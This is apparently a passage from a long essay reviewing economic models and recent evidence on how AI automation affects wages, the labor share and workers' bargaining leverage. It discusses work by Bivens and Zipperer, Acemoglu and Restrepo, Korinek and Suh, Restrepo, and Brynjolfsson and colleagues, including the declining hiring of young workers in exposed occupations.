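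Bivens and Zipperer's best example is long-haul trucking. Trucks carry a "black box" originally meant to check whether drivers took their required rest. Companies now use it to pay drivers only for time spent moving cargo. During the port backlogs of 2021 and 2022, drivers often waited for hours or days without pay, though the same box could have proved they were waiting in line. Trucking was once highly unionized, and Bivens and Zipperer think the Teamsters, the truckers' union, would have kept such a device out in the 1950s. The drivers were as necessary as crane operators during the backlog, but being necessary didn't get them paid for the wait.

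The history of the whole economy also gives their argument some support. American productivity grew by about 4.1 percent a year in the business cycle that began in 1948, when unemployment averaged 4.2 percent. In the cycle that began in 2007, productivity grew by only 1.5 percent a year and unemployment averaged 6.4 percent. In the late 1990s, the internet spread quickly while low unemployment pushed up typical wages. If fast technological change were enough to hurt workers, they should have done worse in the 1948 cycle and the late 1990s.

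Bivens and Zipperer concede that employers with too much power can use new technology to take more of a firm's output. But they claim that banning AI progress would do nothing to help workers. They propose strengthening social insurance and unions and keeping unemployment low. In the formula, better benefits raise b and stronger unions raise β. Low unemployment raises both b and c, because workers can find other jobs and employers struggle to find other workers.

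The OECD study *Automation and occupational wage trends* partly supports them. It estimates that if American union coverage had stayed at its 1984 level, pay in highly routine occupations might have kept pace with pay in low-wage occupations until 2015, instead of falling behind. But it also suggests that such gains may increasingly lead to job losses in these occupations. This would be expected if unions can move wages toward c but not change c.

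### How technology changes the bargain

The best reply to Bivens and Zipperer is to agree that employers have power, but to add that part of it comes from what they can do if a worker says no, and that technology changes those options.

Leduc and Liu (2020), in *Robots or Workers?*, built this into a model of the American economy. A firm with an unfilled job can automate it if the cost is low enough, or else try to hire someone. The option to automate later makes it less costly to leave the job open, so the firm can hold out for a lower wage. It also makes creating jobs more attractive, so employment can rise while the threat of automation keeps wages down. This is roughly what happened in the United States in the years before the pandemic. The published version (Leduc and Liu, 2024) makes the same argument.

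Leduc and Liu also tested whether a lower bargaining share for workers could produce these results by itself. They removed changes in automation from the model and cut the share, β, from 0.5 to 0.25. When they then simulated an economic boom in which firms and households put more value on future income, wages rose slightly. In the full model, the same boom made automation more attractive and wages fell. So, at least in this model, lowering β is a poor way to represent the effect of a better replacement for workers. But Leduc and Liu fitted the model to American data from 1985 to 2018, so its good match with those data is weak evidence that the threat of automation was the true cause.

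Leduc and Liu's model is a problem for Bivens and Zipperer's claim that technology is largely neutral for distribution in models where employers have power. In Leduc and Liu's model, workers and firms have trouble finding each other and bargain over pay, and a cheaper robot still lowers wages. In *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023), technology can raise or lower workers' bargaining power. The direction probably depends on the kind of technology, as Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson suggest in a 2026 paper for the Hamilton Project that distinguishes tools that make human skills more valuable from tools that can make them less valuable.

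German data suggest that workers' leverage depends on both technology and institutions such as unions. In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) estimated that manufacturing workers received, on average, 79 cents in pay for each extra euro they brought in. Where local industries were more exposed to robots, employers gained power over routine workers, specifically in areas of East Germany with weaker unions.

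This seems to conflict with Arnoud's finding that the threat did more damage where unions were strong, but Arnoud measures wages, while Byambasuren measures the gap between pay and what workers bring in. Unions may also affect two separate terms in the formula. A union that only bargains over pay raises β, which leaves its members with more to lose, while one that can also make workers harder to replace raises c. The Writers Guild of America did some of this when it won a contract that bars studios from using AI to undermine writers' claims to credit.

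How much Bivens and Zipperer's remedies can achieve depends on how close the AI's price, c, is to the worker's fallback income, b. When the worker has no substitute, increasing her bargaining share from 0.5 to 0.9 raises her pay by 24 dollars a day. If an AI can do the job for 60 dollars a day, the same increase adds only 8 dollars, and if the AI's price is 40, it adds nothing. Better benefits would still help her, but if they exceed the price of the AI, she will lose the job and live on the benefits. The oil workers who struck against Shell in 1962 were in much the same position, because they had a union but the company had little need of their labor.

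That makes their historical evidence less reassuring. Past technologies lowered the price of some kinds of work but left plenty of others, so displaced workers kept an outside option. Bivens and Zipperer also assumed in 2024 that AI would add at most about one percentage point a year to productivity growth, which would only return it to the pace of the postwar decades. An AI that could do most jobs would lower c and b for nearly everyone at once, which did not happen in the 1950s or the 1990s.

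In a May 2026 webinar, the Economic Policy Institute still described its alarm level as "pretty low". But when the moderator asked what to do if AI did cause unprecedented job loss and devalue labor, the institute no longer relied on bargaining. It answered that whoever owned the AI would get the benefits while everyone else lost, and that "ownership has to be redistributed" (Economic Policy Institute, 2026). A share in an AI company would pay its holder an income even if no employer needed her. It would give her leverage only if she and the other small shareholders could together withhold their capital or outvote the managers.

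## How economists model displacement and the labor share

Whether workers ever reach the point where only ownership can help them depends on how wages change as machines take over more work. Economists mostly study this with task-based models, in which a firm or country produces its output through many tasks, each done by people or machines. A hospital, for instance, reads scans, changes dressings and bills insurers. If a machine starts reading the scans, it takes over one task, and the radiologist may keep her job.

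### How automation can raise or lower wages

Many later models build on *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018), in which automation has two opposite effects on wages. The displacement effect lowers wages because people who lose a task to machines crowd into the tasks that remain. The productivity effect raises them because cheaper production increases output, and therefore demand for the work people still do. A third effect comes from new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, such as designing web pages after the web appeared. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls this the reinstatement effect. In that paper's model, new tasks always raise both the demand for labor and its share of income.

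The arithmetic is easiest if buyers spend a fixed fraction of their money on each task, whatever it costs. The labor share then equals the share of tasks that people do, and the average wage is the labor share times output per worker. Suppose people do 60 of 100 equally important tasks and output per worker is 100 dollars an hour, so workers earn 60 dollars an hour. If machines take over ten more tasks, the labor share falls to 50 percent, and wages rise only if output per worker grows by more than 20 percent, to above 120 dollars. If it grows to only 110 dollars, the wage falls to 55.

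A ten-point fall in the labor share takes more growth in output per worker to offset when the share is already small. If the share falls from 20 to 10 percent, wages fall unless output per worker doubles.

Whether output grows enough to raise wages depends on how much cheaper the machines are and how many of them there are. In the simple case where the economy has a fixed stock of machines, wages rise only if machines can do the newly automated tasks for less than roughly an eighth of what workers had charged. But if investors keep adding machines until a machine costs no more to use than it did before, wages rise even if machines are only slightly cheaper than workers. Economists call automation "so-so" if it displaces workers and saves little. For example, a self-service till that costs nearly as much as a cashier takes away her job and leaves shoppers' bills about the same.

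The forces that offset displacement were already weakening in the United States before chatbots arrived. Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to explain why American employment had grown more slowly over the three decades before their 2019 paper. They found faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement (the creation of new tasks for workers) and slower productivity growth.

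### A falling share with rising wages

David Autor and B.N. Kausik, in *Resolving the automation paradox*, examined whether a falling labor share has helped or hurt wages. They fitted a standard production function to American data from 1954 to 2019 and to shorter series from 11 other industrialized countries. They concluded that in all 12 countries the labor share was higher than the level that would maximize wages. For the United States, they estimated that a 1 percent fall in the labor share raises the average wage by 2.4 percent. They also estimated that the declining share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth over the period.

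There is some reason to doubt the size of this estimate, because it depends on the units used to measure capital. The formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which for the United States is about 5 if capital is counted in dollars but negative if it is counted in thousands of dollars. In the second case, with the same parameters, a falling labor share would lower wages. A change of units shouldn't reverse the result. The relevant quantity is how much work a machine can do compared with a person, which the machine's dollar value doesn't measure. It is still true that wages can rise as the labor share falls, since that follows from the arithmetic above.

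Autor and Kausik also assume that firms compete and that technology or investment causes the change in the labor share. If the share falls because employers gain market power, they expect wages to fall with nothing to offset the loss. Bivens and Zipperer think something close to this happened in the United States. Economists therefore can't tell from a falling labor share alone whether the change is good or bad for workers.

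Accounts also differ on how far the labor share has fallen. Autor and Kausik, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, put the American share at 67.8 percent in 1987 and 58.4 percent in 2019, which is a steep decline. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stable share near 60 percent, which implies hardly any decline.

For their own estimates, Autor and Kausik used another series, which divides labor's income by the whole of gross domestic product (GDP). On that measure, labor's share fell by an average of 0.1 percent a year between 1954 and 2019, or about 6 percent in total (roughly four percentage points). The bureau's figures imply a fall of 14 percent in half the time. Much of the difference probably comes from what each series measures.

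The bureau's labor share figures normally cover businesses and leave out government, where pay makes up most of recorded output. Statisticians must also decide how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay and how much is profit, and different choices can change the share by several points. GDP includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, so dividing by GDP gives a lower labor share than dividing by income after depreciation. The choice of years matters too, because a series can drift by four points over a lifetime and still look stable next to a century of growth. The economists in Karger's survey started from another figure, 55.5 percent in 2025. Anyone who compares figures from different series may therefore see a sharp fall or recovery in the labor share that didn't happen.

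Average pay could still grow even with the steeper decline. To keep average pay level while the labor share fell from 67.8 to 58.4 percent, output per worker had to rise by 16 percent, or about half a percent a year. American productivity grew about three times that fast even in the weak business cycle that began in 2007. But the average includes the salaries of chief executives, so it can rise while the typical worker's pay stagnates.

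### If people run out of tasks

Plenty of human work remained throughout the years that Autor and Kausik studied. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) ask what would happen if it ran out. They divide work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. They rank these tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that automation steadily moves up the ranking. In their model, the tasks complement each other, so having more of one does little to make up for a lack of another.

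At first, automation raises wages because it frees scarce workers to concentrate on tasks that only people can do. Eventually too many people compete for too few of these tasks, and wages fall. In one example, an economy has ten units of capital for every unit of labor. Wages rise until machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent. By the time machines can do 91 percent of tasks, a unit of labor earns the same as a unit of capital because people and machines are interchangeable. Wages are still rising when machines can do 75 percent of tasks, so a forecast that extended the trend from that point would miss the fall.

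Automation can lower wages, but as owners invest in more machines, labor becomes relatively scarce again and wages recover. The outcome therefore depends on whether automation or investment proceeds faster. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, taking their 20-year and 5-year timelines from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of when AGI might arrive.

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
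|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink quickly at first, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

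In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year. Given the starting values Korinek and Suh chose, wages end up at a little over a third of their initial level.

An endless supply of human tasks doesn't guarantee good wages either. In an overview of these scenarios, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that wages may decline even without full automation if tasks are automated too quickly. With Korinek and Suh's values, this risk arises when the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, because investors then can't build machines fast enough to keep labor scarce. If the fraction shrinks by less than 9 percent a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster.

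Two of their extensions change the outlook for wages considerably. In the first, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and wages eventually fall to the return on capital even with an infinite tail of human tasks. If this resource earns a tenth of all income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years. In the second, society could reserve some jobs for people, such as priests and judges. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing after machines became able to do everything.

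These results depend on perfect competition, full employment and a pace of automation set outside the model. Korinek and Suh also assume that one representative household supplies all the labor and owns all the capital. Because it owns the machines, this household gets richer when wages collapse, whereas a real household that owns none would lose most of its income.

### What it would cost to replace a person

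In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies the long run. He assumes that AGI makes it possible to do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing, including physical work if the computers control machines. He also assumes that the supply of computing grows without limit.

Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, which would hold back growth if it stopped expanding, from "supplementary" work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, which would not. An economy that keeps growing eventually automates all of its bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside AI. People may continue to do some supplementary work without AI.

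Restrepo argues that if people specialized in whatever they do relatively best, as countries do in Ricardo's theory of trade, one part of the economy would have ever more computing while the other had a fixed number of people. If people alone produced the energy, for instance, a shortage of energy would hold back everything else, so it would be worth using AI there too.

Wages do not fall to zero. Suppose an AI could do a nurse's most demanding work, but each hour of it used computing that could otherwise produce 30 dollars' worth of goods. Employing the nurse frees that computing for other uses, so she earns 30 dollars an hour. This is the ceiling c from the bargaining formula, applied to the whole economy. People whose work nobody automates, such as a violinist, earn less than the ceiling and might never get a raise even if they keep their jobs for life, because employers would automate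 the work if it paid more than the ceiling.

Since the number of people stays limited while computing grows, the labor share approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that today's computers together can perform about 10^21, as many as 1,000 to 100,000 brains. With 8 billion people, computing would have to grow by a factor of about 700,000 to 70 million for the ceiling on labor's share to fall to 10 percent. That would take 35 to 47 years at the pace Restrepo reports since 2007, roughly a thousandfold in 18 years. It would happen sooner if AI could do most jobs with much less computing than a brain uses, as seems likely for bookkeeping.

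Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, because otherwise a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and earn what they used to. This is consistent with Korinek and Suh's model, in which workers lose nearly two-thirds of their pay, because the economy before AGI in Restrepo's proof has no computing at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages after full automation equal what people would earn if machines could do nothing. Present-day workers are paid more than that because they work with machines, and in a zone without AGI they would have to compete with the AGI economy for land, energy and equipment. Restrepo's proof assumes that people and computing are the only scarce resources. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails if other resources are scarce, but expects any resulting fall in wages to be limited because AGI would also help to expand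 the supply of those resources.

The transition to this outcome could be gradual or abrupt. If computing is the constraint, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful but progress depends on better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly disrupt an occupation. When machines take over the last task a group of workers can do, their wages drop suddenly because they have no other work to move to. For Restrepo, a central policy question is how to share these risks among workers.

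### When firms lose their own customers

In both AGI models, competing firms automate the amount that makes the economy as productive as possible. In Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas's *The AI Layoff Trap*, however, each firm automates too much because its rivals bear most of the resulting loss in demand.

In an example using their illustrative values, a worker costs 100 dollars and an AI does the same work for 30, so a firm saves 70 on each job it automates, before the cost of fitting AI into the job. The displaced worker recovers 30 percent of her lost income elsewhere and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 dollars in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that displaced her loses only 3.50 of that. It will keep automating until the cost of fitting AI into one more job reaches 66.50, while ten firms acting together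 would stop at 35. If these costs rise steadily from job to job, competition leads the firms to automate nearly twice as many jobs as would maximize their joint profits.

Falk and Tsoukalas find that more competition widens the gap, and so does more productive AI, because each firm hopes to take customers from the others. A tax of 31.50 dollars per automated job would close the gap. A basic income or a tax on profits would not, because neither changes what a firm gains from automating one more job. Retraining workers or giving them a share of profits would narrow the gap somewhat.

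The weakest assumption in the basic version of the model is that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. With the numbers above, the problem disappears if they spend half. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that adding more industries would make the problem worse, because each round of layoffs would reduce spending everywhere. But money that leaves one industry can also create demand in another, as when a retailer's owners invest in data centers and electricians get the work. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement on the scale they describe has not appeared so far. They say the telltale sign would be profits that fall during mass layoffs, which would be hard to explain with other models.

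Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could benefit workers considerably but would sacrifice a growing fraction of output. *The AI Layoff Trap* finds that a well-chosen tax on automation raises both workers' incomes and total profits. Both pairs of economists model work as a set of tasks and worry about displaced workers, but they disagree about whether owners would lose from such a tax.

### Expertise and new work

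Automation can also change a worker's bargaining position by changing how many other people could do her job. *Beyond Job Displacement*, by Autor and Thompson, compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Both did a lot of routine work that computers later took over. Over about four decades, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent and their employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent and their employment grew by 175 percent.

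Autor and Thompson explain this by the tasks that computers took over. Accounting software did the filing and simple sums, which left accounting clerks with harder problems that fewer people could solve. Scanners and inventory systems took over the tracking and pricing that had required training. Inventory clerks were left with counting and stocking shelves, which most people can do, so they faced new competition from other workers. Their occupation nearly tripled in size, so a researcher studying job losses would have counted it as a success, even though each clerk became easier to replace.

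The same pattern appears across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. Autor and Thompson measured expertise by how specialized the vocabulary in task descriptions was. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent. This is only a correlation, since other changes in an occupation could affect both its vocabulary and its pay, but it helps explain why automation so often raises wages in one routine job and lowers them in another. AI may do both within a single occupation such as programming, where it relieves senior programmers of chores but takes over the basic coding that junior programmers were hired to do.

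Autor and Thompson also think new human work may well keep appearing. About 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Few farmers in 1900 could have imagined a software engineer, so being unable to name the jobs of 2050 is weak evidence that there won't be any. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but less sure about 2040 and 2050. They warn that new work usually goes to different people from those who lost the old work, and may not come soon enough to make up for the losses.

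Korinek and Suh answer the historical evidence well by pointing out that a new job can be a combination of old abilities. Prompt engineering, for example, combines abilities such as deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. An AI that already has those abilities can do the new job as soon as it exists. Past machines lacked most human abilities, so new combinations of them usually still needed people. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether new jobs will need something that AI can't do or that customers want from a person. Restrepo doubts that customers will want a person, and asks who would keep a sick child from a superb AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for funerals or football matches.

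### Who owns the machines, and who makes the rules

If wages fall, what happens to people's power depends on who owns the machines and whether governments will tax them. Most of these models take both as given, and Kulveit has criticized economists for this omission. Korinek and Suh model a single household, so no group can exploit or outvote another. Falk and Tsoukalas assume a government willing and able to set the right tax. Restrepo expects most income to go to owners of computing and suggests sharing it through a universal income or by treating computing as a public resource, but the model doesn't include owners who might lobby against this.

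Restrepo comes closest to discussing leverage in a remark about the meaning of work. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but "In the AGI world, we would not be missed." Restrepo means that people would lose the sense that their efforts matter to others. The remark could also apply to leverage, because a general strike would not disrupt an economy that did not need workers.

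Some economists do make power part of the explanation. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that higher productivity does not automatically raise wages. In medieval Europe, better mills and farming methods mostly enriched lords and the church. In industrial Britain, workers gained little for decades, until newer technologies created more work for them and they won unions and the vote. Acemoglu and Johnson think powerful people also influence which technologies get built, and tend to favor those that serve their own interests. A stronger union could therefore win workers a larger share of the proceeds and also push the firm toward tools that make them more useful, which would raise c as well as β.

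This historical argument is harder to test than the models above because it isn't expressed in equations. It also depends on people still having useful work that technology could be steered toward. If an AGI could do every task for less than the lowest wage a person would accept, a union might still delay its adoption, but would have little to gain from demanding better tools for workers.

Autor and Kausik end their otherwise reassuring paper with a worry based on mineral-rich countries, which tend to have low labor shares, great inequality and poor records on democracy. Norway, which invests its oil profits in a public fund, is an exception. Autor and Thompson go further and doubt that democracy could survive for long without a labor market. They think a crisis could come well before AI made all human work obsolete, if labor's share of income fell steeply within a decade or two. They suggest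 universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in productive assets from birth, because a basic income needs continuing political support. But universal basic capital would need political support too, because a government could tax away the dividends.

Autor and Thompson think voters see workers as contributors who have earned a claim on the country's wealth, and see adults without jobs as a burden. They point out that American lawmakers already treat jobless adults of working age harshly. This concern is different from a loss of leverage. If voters' attitude toward the jobless is the main danger, guaranteed jobs that other voters respected might protect democracy even if nobody needed the work. Such jobs would not restore leverage, because people who do unneeded work can't put pressure on anyone by stopping.

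## What the employment data show so far

AI could hurt workers by removing their jobs or by weakening their bargaining position in the jobs they keep. Labor statistics mostly measure job losses. A payroll record can show that a bank has gone from 50 tellers to 40, but not whether the remaining 40 could still get a raise by threatening to leave. Researchers have therefore produced a good deal of evidence on displacement since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but much less on economic leverage.

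### Fewer young people hired

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by how easily a language model could take over or speed up their tasks. Software development and customer service are highly exposed by this measure, while construction is not.

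They found no broad loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group. They cite others, including Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, who also found no widespread decline in exposed jobs.

Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

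The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them. Employment held steady or rose, especially for older workers, in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

One good reason to doubt the size of the gap is that exposed jobs tend to employ graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar proportions of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, might have hurt educated young people. But AI is also good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect.

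The other reason is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, too small a gap to distinguish from zero. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms.

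The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a new nonprofit that funds retraining, wrote a November 2026 report on white-collar workers of all ages. Its main finding is that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so more than half of the "missing" jobs were never added. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

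The report attributes the shortfall to people not being hired. But the size of the shortfall depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and the researchers caution that interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may also have contributed. A retraining charity might have some interest in the problem looking large. But *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the charity's partners, and these three presumably don't want AI to be blamed.

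France shows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France article, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since late 2022 firms have cut permanent hires of young people more sharply in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer contracts are also ending, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms' records would predict.

### Studies that find little or no effect

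The best evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark, where researchers could see which workers and employers actually used AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent.

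They also found the American pattern of falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young staff more than others had. If AI were replacing junior workers directly, the cuts should have been deeper where people used it.

This makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to AI, although AI could still reduce hiring at firms that have not adopted it. A firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work in two years, or hire fewer people because it has lost customers to a rival that uses AI.

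The Danish data are also old for this technology, because workers in 2024 had no tool comparable to GPT-5.4, which was released in March 2026. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports a test on 220 realistic office tasks in which expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as equal to or better than a professional's 83 percent of the time.

More recent evidence is mixed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a monthly household survey to examine the summer of 2026. They found that unemployment among recent American graduates had not jumped compared with earlier summers, or risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change the conclusion. In the same month, Palmer (2026), in *AI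 Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reported new data suggesting that computer science graduates, among others, faced a job market as tough as in a major recession.

Both could be right. Computer science graduates are a small fraction of all graduates, and the unemployment rate counts one who takes a job in a restaurant as employed. The household survey is also small, so it could miss a real change in one field.

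Surveys that ask workers whether AI took their jobs similarly miss hiring that AI prevented. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent said they had won a promotion or other advancement because of it. This is good evidence against mass layoffs. But people who were never hired can't report losing a job, and applicants can't know whether there would have been a vacancy without AI.

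### Interest rates, the pandemic and outsourcing

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, so they could have caused a hiring slump at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each occupation had responded to past rate changes, and the gap barely changed. This test is limited because their measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that produce goods. The stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

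Over-hiring during the pandemic explains more of the decline. Employment in the most exposed jobs had boomed relative to the least exposed, and by mid-2020 young workers' relative employment in those jobs was 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. It has since dropped by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that drop only reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022, but the remaining 17 or so took it well below its pre-pandemic level. Excluding technology firms, the most obvious over-hirers, makes little difference.

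Outsourcing is harder to rule out. A company that has learned to manage remote workers can also hire them in a country with lower wages. The decline also appears in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so outsourcing can't be the whole explanation. But Lambert and Schindler found, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reconcile that study with their own. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment among recent graduates in 2026 was related to remote work.

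AI is probably part of the cause, because none of the other explanations naturally predicts that losses would be concentrated among young people in jobs where AI does the task itself. AI could account for anywhere from a small part to most of the gap.

### Why slow hiring weakens people who have jobs

A fall in hiring can weaken workers' bargaining position even without layoffs, because it worsens their outside options. Suppose an insurance clerk's work is worth 100 dollars a day, nobody could replace her for less, and she and her employer have equal bargaining shares. If she quit, she would have an 80 percent chance of soon finding another job at 60 dollars a day, and would otherwise live on 20 dollars a day in benefits. Her outside option is then worth 52 dollars a day on average, and by the bargaining formula she earns 76.

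If other insurers stop recruiting and her chance of finding a job drops to 40 percent, her outside option is worth 36 dollars and her wage falls to 68, even if her own employer doesn't use AI. She could also become cheaper to replace, because each vacancy would attract more applicants.

Employers rarely cut pay outright. The clerk would more likely get smaller raises for a few years, or a worse schedule, and neither would show up in a count of jobs.

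Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, applies the same argument to strong job markets. "Tighter job markets give workers options," he wrote in an essay quoted by Irwin and Brown. He argues there that governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. A fall in hiring weakens workers' bargaining position whatever its cause. High interest rates would weaken the clerk's position as much as AI would, but she could expect to recover once rates came down.

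If firms train few juniors today, experienced workers may be scarce in ten years. Those who remain could negotiate better terms, unless AI has learned to do their work by then.

### What pay shows about leverage

If slow hiring has already weakened workers in exposed jobs, their pay should be growing more slowly. In the ADP data, base pay trends have differed little by age or exposure. But a firm that stops hiring lower-paid junior workers raises its average salary without giving anyone a raise, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who had stayed at the same firm. These workers' inflation-adjusted pay had grown more slowly in more exposed jobs, for older workers as well as young ones.

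Among new hires, by contrast, young people's starting pay showed no clear relationship with exposure, while older people's rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. Experienced workers who can still find a new job may therefore be gaining leverage, while those who stay in their current jobs may be losing some. These pay differences are all small compared with the gap in employment. The data also exclude bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in many exposed jobs.

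Most workers in the Danish study negotiate with their employers every year, so they had regular chances to get better or worse terms. That makes the study look like stronger evidence that leverage hasn't changed, but it would miss the most likely kind of loss because it compares workers who use chatbots with workers who don't. If the mere existence of a cheap substitute weakens every accountant in Denmark, both groups of accountants will lose equally and the comparison will show no effect. Arnoud found signs of this kind of threat in older American data.

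The study offers a little more evidence on whether workers share in the gains from AI. An earlier version, *Large Language Models* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), estimated average time savings of 3 percent. If a worker who produced $100 of output a day and earned $70 began to produce $103, splitting the extra $3 equally would raise her pay by $1.50, or about 2 percent. The newer version can barely rule out a raise of that size, but the earlier one ruled out effects larger than 1 percent and attributed the small effects to both modest productivity gains and weak pass-through to wages. Saved time may also be worth less than it appears, for example if a worker spends it on less important tasks.

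In Jacobs's survey, people who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would accept a smaller guaranteed income to leave it. For each standard deviation increase in perceived threat, they asked for two to four percentage points less of their salary. This may be an indirect sign of weaker bargaining power, since someone who expects to lose a job soon gives up less by leaving it and might also settle for less in a pay negotiation. But Jacobs warns that the causation is unclear, since pessimistic people may both fear AI and ask for less.

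### Quits, strikes and contracts

More direct measures of leverage exist for the economy as a whole, but they are hard to connect to AI. When many people quit, they usually expect to find something better. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts quits by industry and not by occupation, so a hospital's surgeons and its billing clerks are in the same group. ADP's separation rate can be broken down by occupation, but it combines quits with dismissals and all other departures. That rate has fallen since 2022. Employers may be dismissing fewer people, which would be good for workers' leverage, or fewer people may dare to quit, which would be a sign that workers had lost some.

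The pay gain from switching jobs would be a better measure, because it shows what a worker's outside option is worth. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta compares pay growth for people who switch jobs and people who stay, but its data come from the same household survey, which includes too few young customer service staff to reveal much about them. There is no good measure of how far AI has changed workers' outside options in particular occupations, or of what it would cost their employers to replace them.

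A strike is a direct test of workers' leverage, because it shows what an employer will concede to get them back to work. Members of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA struck against American video game companies from July 2024 to July 2025, largely over AI. They won a rule that companies need a performer's consent to use a digital replica, and the right to suspend that consent for new material during a strike. This right protects performers' ability to withhold their work, because a company could otherwise use a striking actor's replica to record new lines.

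This is still weak evidence about workers in general. An insurer rarely needs one particular clerk the way a game company may need one particular voice, and only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union. Counting strikes wouldn't solve the problem, because workers who expect to lose don't usually strike, and a year with few strikes could mean that workers are satisfied or that they are weak. Counting AI clauses wouldn't solve it either, because the unions that win limits on AI tend to be those that already had leverage, as the Hollywood writers did.

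### Which account the findings fit

The most widely discussed finding about AI and jobs, a decline in entry-level positions, would fit all three groups' accounts, so it does almost nothing to show which of them is right. Economists would say that firms have automated the tasks they used to give to juniors. Ethicists would point out that the people harmed first have little power. Alignment researchers could see an early step toward an economy that needs few people.

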